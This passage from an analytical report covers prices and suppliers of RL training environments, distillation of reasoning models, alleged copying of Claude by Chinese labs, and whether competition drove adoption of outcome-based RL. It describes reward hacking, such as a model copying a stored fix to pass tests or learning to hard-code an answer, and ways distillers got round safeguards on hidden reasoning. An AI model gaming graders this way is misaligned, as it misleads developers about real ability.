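|---|---|
| One task | \$200–\$2,000; rarely, \$20,000 for complex software work |
| Imitation of a website | About \$20,000 |
| Detailed imitation of a product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
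| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

An expensive environment pays off only if it supports many tasks. If an imitation of Slack costs \$300,000 to build and each task costs another \$1,000, the total is \$4,000 per task with 100 tasks and \$1,300 per task with 1,000.

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, large laboratories and smaller model developers, half in calls and half in writing, and had four others check some of the findings. The answers are enough to establish rough prices, especially where buyers and sellers agree, as they did on the price of a task. But the sample was not random, and the sellers had some reason to quote high prices, so the answers cannot establish an average price or the size of the market.

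According to the interviews, buyers first wanted mathematics and coding tasks, and coding is still in great demand. Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking, partly because, according to one founder, skills learned on them don't transfer as well to other work. Demand is growing for office tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, and for longer tasks that involve several programs.

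Buyers complained about quality. A researcher at one laboratory said many suppliers used AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which were useless for training. Suppliers said managing experts was harder than finding them, and a researcher worried about contractors who secretly let a language model do the work. One founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

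### Reward hacking as a production cost

Interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good task. For example, a software project's stored history may include the programmer's later fix. A model that finds this fix can copy it and pass every test without repairing anything itself. The supplier has to remove that part of the history, and perhaps also stop the model from finding the solution on the web. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to check a task for such loopholes.

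A buyer has good reason to pay for this work. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that a developer spends about \$2,400 on computation for each task during RL. Suppose 30% of the tasks priced at \$200 have a grader that the model can fool, but only 5% of those priced at \$1,000 do. Including computation, each sound task costs

$$\frac{200+2{,}400}{0.70}\approx \$3{,}714 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1{,}000+2{,}400}{0.95}\approx \$3{,}579.$$

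The expensive tasks cost slightly less overall, even before counting the harm from bad tasks, which train the model to cheat. The failure rates are invented, and Mechanize has an interest in showing that cheap tasks end up costing more. But the argument holds whenever computation costs much more than the task.

Suppliers also have to keep updating their environments because checking gets harder as models improve, according to Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an investor's analysis.

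Some of this spending also improves safety, because a model trained with sound graders learns fewer tricks for earning reward without doing the task. But developers have more commercial reason to pay for fixes to loopholes that spoil training than for checks on behavior customers won't notice, such as an agent opening private files it didn't need.

### The suppliers

The largest suppliers began by selling human labour. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Surge, a data-labelling company, had \$1.2 billion in revenue in 2024 and then set up a unit for RL environments. Its rival Scale AI lost important contracts with OpenAI and Google after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

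Mercor started as a hiring platform and now pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write tasks and rubrics. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of \$614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor raised \$750 million in November. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the latest month's gross sales at \$250 million, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Mercor passes a significant share of its gross revenue on to its experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The revenue and sales figures also include services other than RL environments.

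Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that specialize in environments in January 2026. Almost all were at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. Mechanize concentrates on a few detailed environments for software engineering and reportedly works with Anthropic. Fleet copies popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel. In mid-2026, The Information reported that Fleet's annualized revenue had grown from \$1 million to more than \$60 million in well under a year, citing a person who knew about the company's funding talks.

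The bigger companies have begun to buy the specialists. Mercor acquired Sepal AI in February 2026, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), and Deeptune in July. Deeptune simulated the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and software operations engineers, and had raised \$43 million in March, according to Fortune (2026). Its work complemented Mercor's. Mercor's experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune built the applications in which models attempted them, according to Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026).

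Prime Intellect runs an open hub where anyone can share environments, and it sells the computing power to train models on them. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a Prime Intellect founder says the company aims to give start-ups and other businesses the infrastructure that large laboratories keep to themselves. The investor Mayfield reported in mid-2026 that the company had raised \$130 million at a \$1 billion valuation.

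Developers also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this. Building in-house avoids the supplier's profit margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for human data and that xAI has hired tutors since it launched. Google already owns Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to build imitations of them for training.

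### The billion-dollar report

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The article described how Anthropic, OpenAI and others were teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. Retellings made the spending sound more settled than it was; Çelebi, for instance, called it a reported plan.

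Wing VC's estimate is much lower. In January 2026 it put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at "tens of millions annually" and expected that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even \$90 million growing fivefold would be only \$450 million. The two figures may cover different things, because a laboratory could also count experts' work or environments for other fields. The low estimate has some weight because an investor in young companies would be more likely to exaggerate a market than to play it down.

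Later figures come from the sellers. Model makers paid Mercor about \$560 million in the first half of 2026, and Mercor is one of several large suppliers. One big laboratory could therefore plausibly spend a billion dollars a year if that covers all the training data and expert work it buys. The sales figures don't show how much Anthropic paid or how much of the money was for environments.

At \$1,000 per task, \$1 billion would buy a million tasks, compared with the roughly 88,000 reasoning problems that DeepSeek used for R1. Mechanize estimates that training on a million tasks would cost another \$2.4 billion in computation. Anthropic could afford the tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least \$5.93 billion on computation for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is nearly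 twelve times the \$500 million it would spend on tasks in six months with an annual budget of \$1 billion.

### Does the market push developers towards reinforcement learning?

Suppliers gain when developers do more RL, and they have the money to promote it. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) argues that agents fail at simple office tasks because they lack experience, which they can get only by practising in the environment where the work takes place. He may be right, but he was announcing the purchase of a company that builds such environments. Nvidia, which sells the processors that RL runs on, is an investor in Mercor, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, invested in Deeptune. These connections give people a financial interest in RL, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a training plan because of it.

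More importantly, sharing tasks lowers their price. If an exclusive task costs \$2,000, a shared one costs \$400–\$500, and the supplier earns as much from four or five shared sales as from one exclusive sale. A developer that comes late to RL can therefore buy tasks for a fraction of what it would cost to commission them alone. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments greatly improved two of their models, but they cite no documents. Prime Intellect's open hub lowers the cost of starting further.

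Prices may also fall. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies to make the product interchangeable and cheaper, with the suppliers' investors bearing part of the cost. Suppliers are automating too. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But no price series shows that tasks have become cheaper, and tasks that are longer and more realistic cost more to make.

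The case that suppliers merely respond to demand is strong. OpenAI had released o1 before most of this market existed. The money comes overwhelmingly from model makers, and Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. Small companies with one to three customers have little influence over how a laboratory trains its models. Scale AI's lost contracts show that even a large supplier can be replaced. But Foody told Lazarus that every leading laboratory had expanded its business with Mercor after hackers stole data from the company in March 2026.

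Suppliers don't depend entirely on RL either. A developer can use the same environments to test a model, or to collect successful attempts for SFT. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories trailing the leaders tended to be more interested in SFT, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. A developer that relied mostly on imitation could therefore still be a customer, but it would have to buy solutions written by people or another model, because repeatedly fine-tuning on its own model's successes would amount to RL.

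The market arose because laboratories wanted training tasks, but its suppliers have since made it easier for other developers to begin RL. Smaller developers no longer need a large team of their own, which puts more pressure on a rival that holds back. That pressure could spread beyond the laboratories. By November 2026 Mercor had more than 100 customers, and Foody attributed its recent growth to businesses that were starting to test and train their own models.

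## Can a developer copy models that others trained with reinforcement learning?

The cheapest worked solutions come from another company's model. Distillation needs only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can keep using imitation even if the model it copies learned through RL.

For a while, training on a stronger model's answers seemed to transfer little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The copies picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and crowd workers at first rated them about as highly as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and problem solving, they hardly improved on their base models, except at tasks that the copied answers covered well.

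Reasoning models gave developers better material to imitate. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often left out the work behind them, but a long chain of thought includes that work, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the copy on every token of it. Base models had also improved by 2025, so the results that followed were not due to the reasoning transcripts alone.

### Copying the reasoning

DeepSeek compared copying with RL on the same small model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model from Alibaba. It trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science. It trained the other only with SFT, on 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the following percentage scores, including results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

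| Test | Small model after RL | Small model after copying R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The copy scored higher in every comparison, and training it took far less computation, not counting the computation used to train R1. Even a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

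Mistral, a French developer, found a much smaller advantage for copying over RL alone than DeepSeek did. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 after copying a larger Mistral model and 58.9 after RL alone, while the equivalent averages for DeepSeek are 71.6 and 58.5. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites Mistral's result and concludes that small models need distillation to perform well, but a gap of under two points is weak evidence for that.

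*s1* (2025) describes an attempt with about as little data as LIMA used. The team collected 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 hard and varied ones, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. After SFT on these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the team made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, although that is only two more correct answers on a 30-question exam. Training at this scale takes little compute. *m1* (2025), which applied the s1 settings to medical questions, reports that training a model of the same size took a few hours on 16 processors.

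Training on more examples still improves the copy. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's own copy of that size. They also found that discarding examples with wrong answers did not significantly improve results. A developer copying a model may therefore not need a grader, because the teacher's RL has made most of the reasoning sound.

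Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning shows what a developer gives up by copying a model trained with RL but not using RL itself. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned by SFT from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. It improved on reasoning and on most general tests. Microsoft then gave a second version a short round of RL on about 6,000 mathematics problems, which raised the AIME 2025 score from 62.9% to 78.0%, while the LiveCodeBench score fell from 53.8% to 53.1%. The second version's answers are also about 50% longer, which may account for some of its gain. Still, a 15-point gain from so little RL is a strong temptation for a developer that has promised not to use it.

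### Limits of the copies

Copying works less well for very small models. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long reasoning and do better with shorter examples. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral reports that plain SFT on reasoning left its 3-billion-parameter model repeating itself, sometimes without end. Mistral fixed much of this by training the model on the probabilities a larger model gave to the possible next tokens, instead of only on the token in the transcript. It still trained the model with RL afterward.

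Recent research usually reaches the same conclusion. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT on a teacher's reasoning as simple and competitive for models of about 32 billion parameters, but notes that RL often does better. DeepSeek similarly expected that adding RL would help its copies a lot, and had left it out to test distillation by itself. It also thought that going beyond existing abilities might still take stronger base models and more RL.

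Transcripts record an agent's mistakes and how it fixed them, which human demonstrations mostly leave out. Developers trying to catch up evidently want these records. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation of copying, in February, came from a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax aimed at coding agents, according to an analysis of Chinese developers' reliance on American ones in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In ChinaTalk's view, agentic coding is where Chinese models are closest to American ones.

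None of this isolates the effect of copying, because the Chinese developers also run their own RL. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that their best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. A model from a developer that only copied would presumably score lower than Kimi.

### On-policy distillation

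On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used in the last stage of V4's training, lets a student learn from its own mistakes, because the teacher scores every token the student writes. Suppose the student writes the wrong bound in the `fib` loop, using a token to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.01. The student then receives a signal of $\log(0.01/0.6)\approx-4.1$ at that token, whereas a failed test would show only that the program contained an error somewhere.

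Ordinary distillation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The on-policy version turns the two round, and the result is an RL objective:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This is the first section's $J(\theta)$ for a single prompt, with $\beta=1$. The reward is how much more likely an answer is under the teacher than under the student's starting model $\pi_0$.

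If the teacher began as that same model and RL brought it to the best possible result for some reward $r$, its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the logarithm in the brackets equals $r(x,y)/\beta$ minus a constant. The student is therefore trained on the teacher's old reward without running any tests. Real teachers fall short of that ideal and often start from a different model, but the algebra shows why a ban on graders would not cover this method. DeepSeek-V4's specialist teachers had themselves been trained with RL.

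A developer usually needs the teacher model's parameters to score the student model's text token by token. It can therefore use its own models or openly released ones as teachers, but someone who buys access to Claude gets only text, and can only use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that text.

### Access to a teacher

Copying is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI sells distillation tools to its customers and that the Allen Institute used distillation for Olmo 3. But Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded copying their models to build a competing one as a breach of their terms of service. A developer can avoid this by learning from open-weight models whose licences allow it, but the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to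 Epoch AI.

In February 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of copying their models. In its first report, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through more than 24,000 accounts. In its report of 10 September, it alleged copying on a far larger scale. The figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

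| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June–July |

Anthropic says Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning of three generations of Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Two days before Anthropic's accusation, US agencies including the FBI had named six Chinese companies in an alert about the practice, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

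Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, but outsiders can't easily check what Alibaba did with the answers. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long argument over what separates fraud from normal industry practice.

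Developers' defences focus on protecting their models' reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full chains of thought and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract them. Anthropic also bans accounts and charges for blocked requests. In October, it estimated that these measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens taken by distillers by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimate would not include any campaign that Anthropic failed to detect.

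ChinaTalk lists some ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. An agent's actions are even harder to hide, because the customer's computer must receive an instruction to edit a file or run a test before it can carry it out. A copier can therefore record the sequence of actions, check the resulting code and continue with its own RL.

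### How much followers gain

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it. Only the first figure is based on observation. Epoch AI compared the release dates of models with similar abilities and found an average gap of about seven months.

The second figure comes from computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have grown with computation in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used the scarce evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months. If a lead grows with the logarithm of computation, 13 months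 corresponds to four doublings and 6.5 months to two, so copying would help the followers as much as having four times the computing power.

The sum is close to the observed gap, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the estimate, since other errors could cancel out. ChinaTalk suggests that the real American lead is probably about two months longer, because American companies often hold back their best models before release. It also suggests that followers gain more than 6.5 months when other advantages are included, such as buying older RL environments cheaply. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is roughly the same result, though it starts from a gap of three to six months.

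These estimates are for laboratories that copy and also run RL, so they don't measure how far behind a purely imitative developer would be. One with plenty of computing power could train a better base model than Moonshot's, but it would have to give up the RL that Moonshot adds after copying.

### What a copier depends on

A developer that relies on copying needs other developers to keep doing RL. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back each new model for six more months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and was unlikely to let ByteDance pull ahead. The Information gave another motive for the ban,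 fear of angering the White House.

Depending on rivals' models is also awkward for a developer that avoids RL out of caution. It would be paying a rival for the results of RL, and it would have no model to copy if its rivals avoided RL too.

It would also lose much of the safety argument for imitation, which relied on the text coming from people, with human limits and recognisable habits. Millions of automatic checks shaped R1's reasoning, and a student trained on that reasoning learns whatever the checks favoured. If the teacher has learned to write `return 55`, its transcripts may teach the student to do the same.

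SFT on stored transcripts still has one advantage over RL. The student doesn't search for new ways to fool a grader, so training doesn't keep strengthening a trick just because it works. The developer can also read the transcripts before training and discard the bad ones, but it can only remove bad habits that it recognises. These are easiest to find in the original model's reasoning, which the provider may hide to prevent copying.

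## Was competition the cause, or would the shift have happened anyway?

A developer can copy a rival's training method as well as its model's answers. Within six months of o1-preview, at least six of OpenAI's rivals had released reasoning models. Commercial competition seems to explain the timing, but the rivals might have made the shift at about the same time anyway, because the method had just begun to work or because their researchers had wanted to try it for years.

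These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When the shift should come | Who should adopt RL | Which tasks should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | Soon after a rival succeeds with it | Companies with customers to lose | Tasks customers pay for |
| Technical opportunity | Once base models sometimes succeed | Anyone who can afford it | Tasks that are cheap to check |
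| Safety or research aims | Before there is a product | Research groups | Tasks that help answer a research question |

Coding can't show whether developers were driven by competition or simply took an available opportunity, because code is both easy to check and something customers pay well for. Math contest problems are a better test, since a program can check the answers but few people pay for them. Office work pays well but is hard to check.

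### Reinforcement learning before ChatGPT

Laboratories were planning to use RL long before they had a chatbot to sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices between short video clips. They wanted a way to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. In 2019 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. In December 2021 it described WebGPT, a simple agent that searched the web and cited its sources. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 by then, but it didn't release ChatGPT until a year later.

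The best version of WebGPT didn't use RL, though. OpenAI trained it to imitate people's browsing, had it write 64 answers to each question, and picked the one a reward model scored highest.

All these projects rewarded human approval, so they provide little evidence about training on checked answers. That idea came more from published research on reasoning. *SmolTulu* (2024), a paper on a small language model, credits STaR (2022) with pioneering it. STaR applied the filter-and-fine-tune loop from the first section to reasoning that a model wrote for questions with known answers. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematics that introduced GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1.

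So researchers had found the main ingredients before anyone could copy o1. Weak base models probably held the method back. R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME before RL. If a model solves a problem that often, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success 93% of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups include a success, and the rest give GRPO no training signal. A method can therefore be known for years before it quite suddenly becomes worthwhile as base models improve.

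This suggests that opportunity explains the discovery better than competition does. But the two causes overlap, because companies built those better base models partly to compete with one another.

### Ai2 and the checkable benchmark

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit behind Olmo 3, had nothing to sell but was among the first developers to adopt RL, which suggests that the shift did not require commercial rivalry. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview and two months before R1. The paper described the method as a simplified form of STaR and similar work.

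Ai2 wanted to close the gap between open and closed post-training. At the time, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Ai2 took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through SFT and DPO, then added a final stage of RL on 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from the training sets of the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

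The gains from this last stage were modest:

| Model size (parameters) | Average score before RL | Average score after RL | GPU-hours for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64.4 | 64.8 | 520 |
| 70 billion | 75.9 | 76.0 | 2,880 |
| 405 billion | 79.6 | 80.7 | 11,776 |

Some individual scores changed much more. The largest model's score on MATH rose from 59.9 to 67.3, while the smallest model's safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, says people now see this stage as a precursor to models such as R1. Lambert led the Tülu 3 project, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Tülu 3 did come out before R1.

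Lambert and colleagues chose mathematics and precise instructions because the answers were relatively easy to check. Few people pay for school arithmetic, so technical opportunity explains this choice much better than revenue does. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma similarly advises people running small projects to make the task checkable if they can, because a program's score is instant, nearly free and the same every time.

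But Ai2 was competing too. Its RL prompts matched three benchmarks on which it compared Tülu 3 with models from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, Ettinger and colleagues announced Olmo 3 as part of an effort "to lead open-source AI". In their paper, they call its reasoning version the strongest fully open model of its kind and say it performs nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 with about a sixth of the training tokens.

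Ai2's research aims also give it a reason to follow the industry. In a post about a 2026 conference, it described its mission as building research materials that anyone can study and extend. Outsiders can't properly study the effects of RL if only closed models are trained with it. In December 2026, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a 4-billion-parameter agent that learned to do research entirely in simulated search environments. Companies were already selling agents for the same kind of work.

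### DeepSeek's open release

DeepSeek is harder to classify. A hedge fund backs it, but it released R1's parameters and explained most of its training. A company interested only in beating its rivals would have had good reason to keep the method secret, as OpenAI did. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural practice than a commercial one, and that it earned the company respect.

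But respect helps a company recruit, and R1 made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 for a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for o1. Its openness shows that it cared about more than short-term revenue, but not that it was indifferent to competition.

### Apertus, which waited

The Swiss model Apertus is the most useful comparison, because its developers first chose not to use RL on checked answers and then changed their minds. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version came out in September 2025, a year after o1-preview.

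*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes SFT on about 4 million examples, followed by preference training with QRPO. Like DPO, QRPO trains on stored answers, but it uses a reward score for each answer instead of comparing pairs. The team preferred it to PPO and GRPO because those methods need careful tuning and a lot of computation. The team listed outcome-based RL as future work and had no objection to it in principle.

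Computation can't have been the whole reason. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours. An RL run as small as the one Ai2 did for its own model of that size would have added about 0.05% to that total. The engineering work was probably the larger obstacle for a team training its first big model.

The same team accepted worse performance for a principle it cared about when it removed training data with restrictive licences. In a test on the smaller model, this lowered the average score on 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417 and halved the score on one version of MMLU. Hernández-Cano and colleagues called this trade-off necessary for responsible development.

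Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026), and this time the training included RL with verifiable rewards. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that letting the 8-billion-parameter model reason before answering raises its mathematics scores by up to 20 points. That compares the same model with and without written reasoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of RL. On their motive, they write that fully open models still trail those that publish only their parameters, and that "Apertus exists to close this gap".

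So a public project with no product to defend still compares its model with others, and the press makes the same comparison. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads but says weaknesses on key tasks limit the model's competitiveness. According to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, the next version is due in 2027 and will concentrate on programming, mathematics and agents. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, said Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign ones isn't guaranteed. His argument reflects rivalry between countries, or at least fear of depending on another country.

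Ai2 and Apertus show that a developer can adopt outcome-based RL without much prospect of revenue from it. They don't show what would have happened without commercial AI, because both projects took their materials, and many of their standards, from an industry that competition had already shaped. Ai2's Tülu 3 began with Meta's base models and drew on what companies had disclosed about their methods. The Apertus team used answers from Llama and Qwen models in its preference training.

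### How quickly rivals followed

These are some of the first reasoning models that other companies released to the public after o1-preview came out in September 2024.

| Company | Model | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
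| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

The releases came in quick succession, but this is only limited evidence of rivalry, because several laboratories would also have released such models at about the same time if they had all been waiting for good enough base models. DeepSeek had its algorithm before o1 appeared, and other companies may have been working on theirs too. o1 could still have helped them a great deal by showing that the approach was worth a large investment.

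Release dates can mislead as well. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. It released the model on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the full R1, so from the dates alone the release looks like a hurried reply.

Companies' statements about their rivals are more direct evidence. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly for competitive advantage, and Amodei described a rush to raise RL budgets. A week after R1's release, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Executives may exaggerate a rivalry to sound determined or raise money, but Altman had little reason to invent a change to OpenAI's schedule. His comment is good evidence that rivalry affected when OpenAI released its models, but not that rivalry determined how OpenAI trained them.

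### Speed, scale and the choice of tasks

Opportunity plausibly explains why developers found the method, and competition plausibly explains how fast they adopted it, how much they spent on it and which tasks they trained on. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence that competition mattered is strongest for the speed of the shift. Six companies released reasoning models within six months, while Apertus, a public project, took 22 months to add RL on checked answers. The nonprofit Ai2 also moved quickly, but its first run was small and it didn't have to turn the result into a product for millions of users.

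Competition's effect on the scale of RL is less clear. xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which it used for Grok 4's RL, could supply the GPU-hours of Ai2's largest Tülu 3 run in under four minutes. Much of that difference comes from money, which a rich company without rivals could also have spent. Such a company would have had good reason to take the early steps, when RL was still cheap compared with pretraining. Rivalry better explains the jump to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, since a company with no rival close behind could have waited for better methods and cheaper tasks.

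Mathematics came early at both Ai2 and DeepSeek because answers were easy to check. Demand for office tasks grew later, despite their cost. Ease of checking therefore explains the starting point well, and the prospect of revenue explains much of the expansion to other tasks. Coding, which is also on the Apertus team's list, would probably have come early under either explanation.

Developers can choose different tasks when they have a different customer. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy and Arcee AI (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, an open model for scientific computing. Arcee plans to train it in copies of real research settings, with old Fortran programs, unfinished simulations and conflicting records. The announcement doesn't mention RL, so it is evidence only about the choice of tasks, not the training method. The project also faces competition, as Mint's *The race to build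 an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes Arcee as one of several start-ups hoping to offer an American alternative to Chinese open models.

Without commercial rivalry, outcome-based RL would probably have arrived later and grown more slowly. Nobody can tell from public evidence how much later, because even nonprofit and public developers could learn from what companies had already done. Internal budgets and planning documents from before September 2024 would help, especially if they showed how much RL each laboratory was planning before it saw o1.

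A developer that wants to hold back would need to do more than give up the profit motive. The Apertus team accepted lower performance to respect data licences, and kept that rule in version 1.5. But it didn't treat avoiding outcome-based RL as a similar principle, and it added RL once it could.

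## What would it cost one developer to stay mostly imitative?

The Apertus team accepted lower scores to respect data licences. If a company gave up outcome-based RL for a similar reason, it would lose customers as well as benchmark points. How many customers it lost would depend on exactly what it promised.

### Four versions of the restraint

In this table, each version allows everything in the rows above it.

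| Version | What it adds | What it still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict imitation | Pretraining, and SFT on answers written by people | All RL, preference training, and copying of models trained with RL |
| Preference training only | RLHF and DPO | Rewards for checked results, and copying |
| Distillation | SFT on transcripts from models trained with RL | Outcome-based RL of its own |
| Capped RL | Outcome-based RL up to a limit on computation or task length | RL above the limit |

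Under strict imitation, a developer could still sell models for autocomplete, translation, classification and extracting facts from documents. Customers for these often have good examples to fine-tune on. The developer would have trouble selling a general chatbot, since even in 2022 labellers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised fine-tuned version 73% of the time. It would also have to filter its pretraining data, because the web now contains a lot of text written by models trained with RL.

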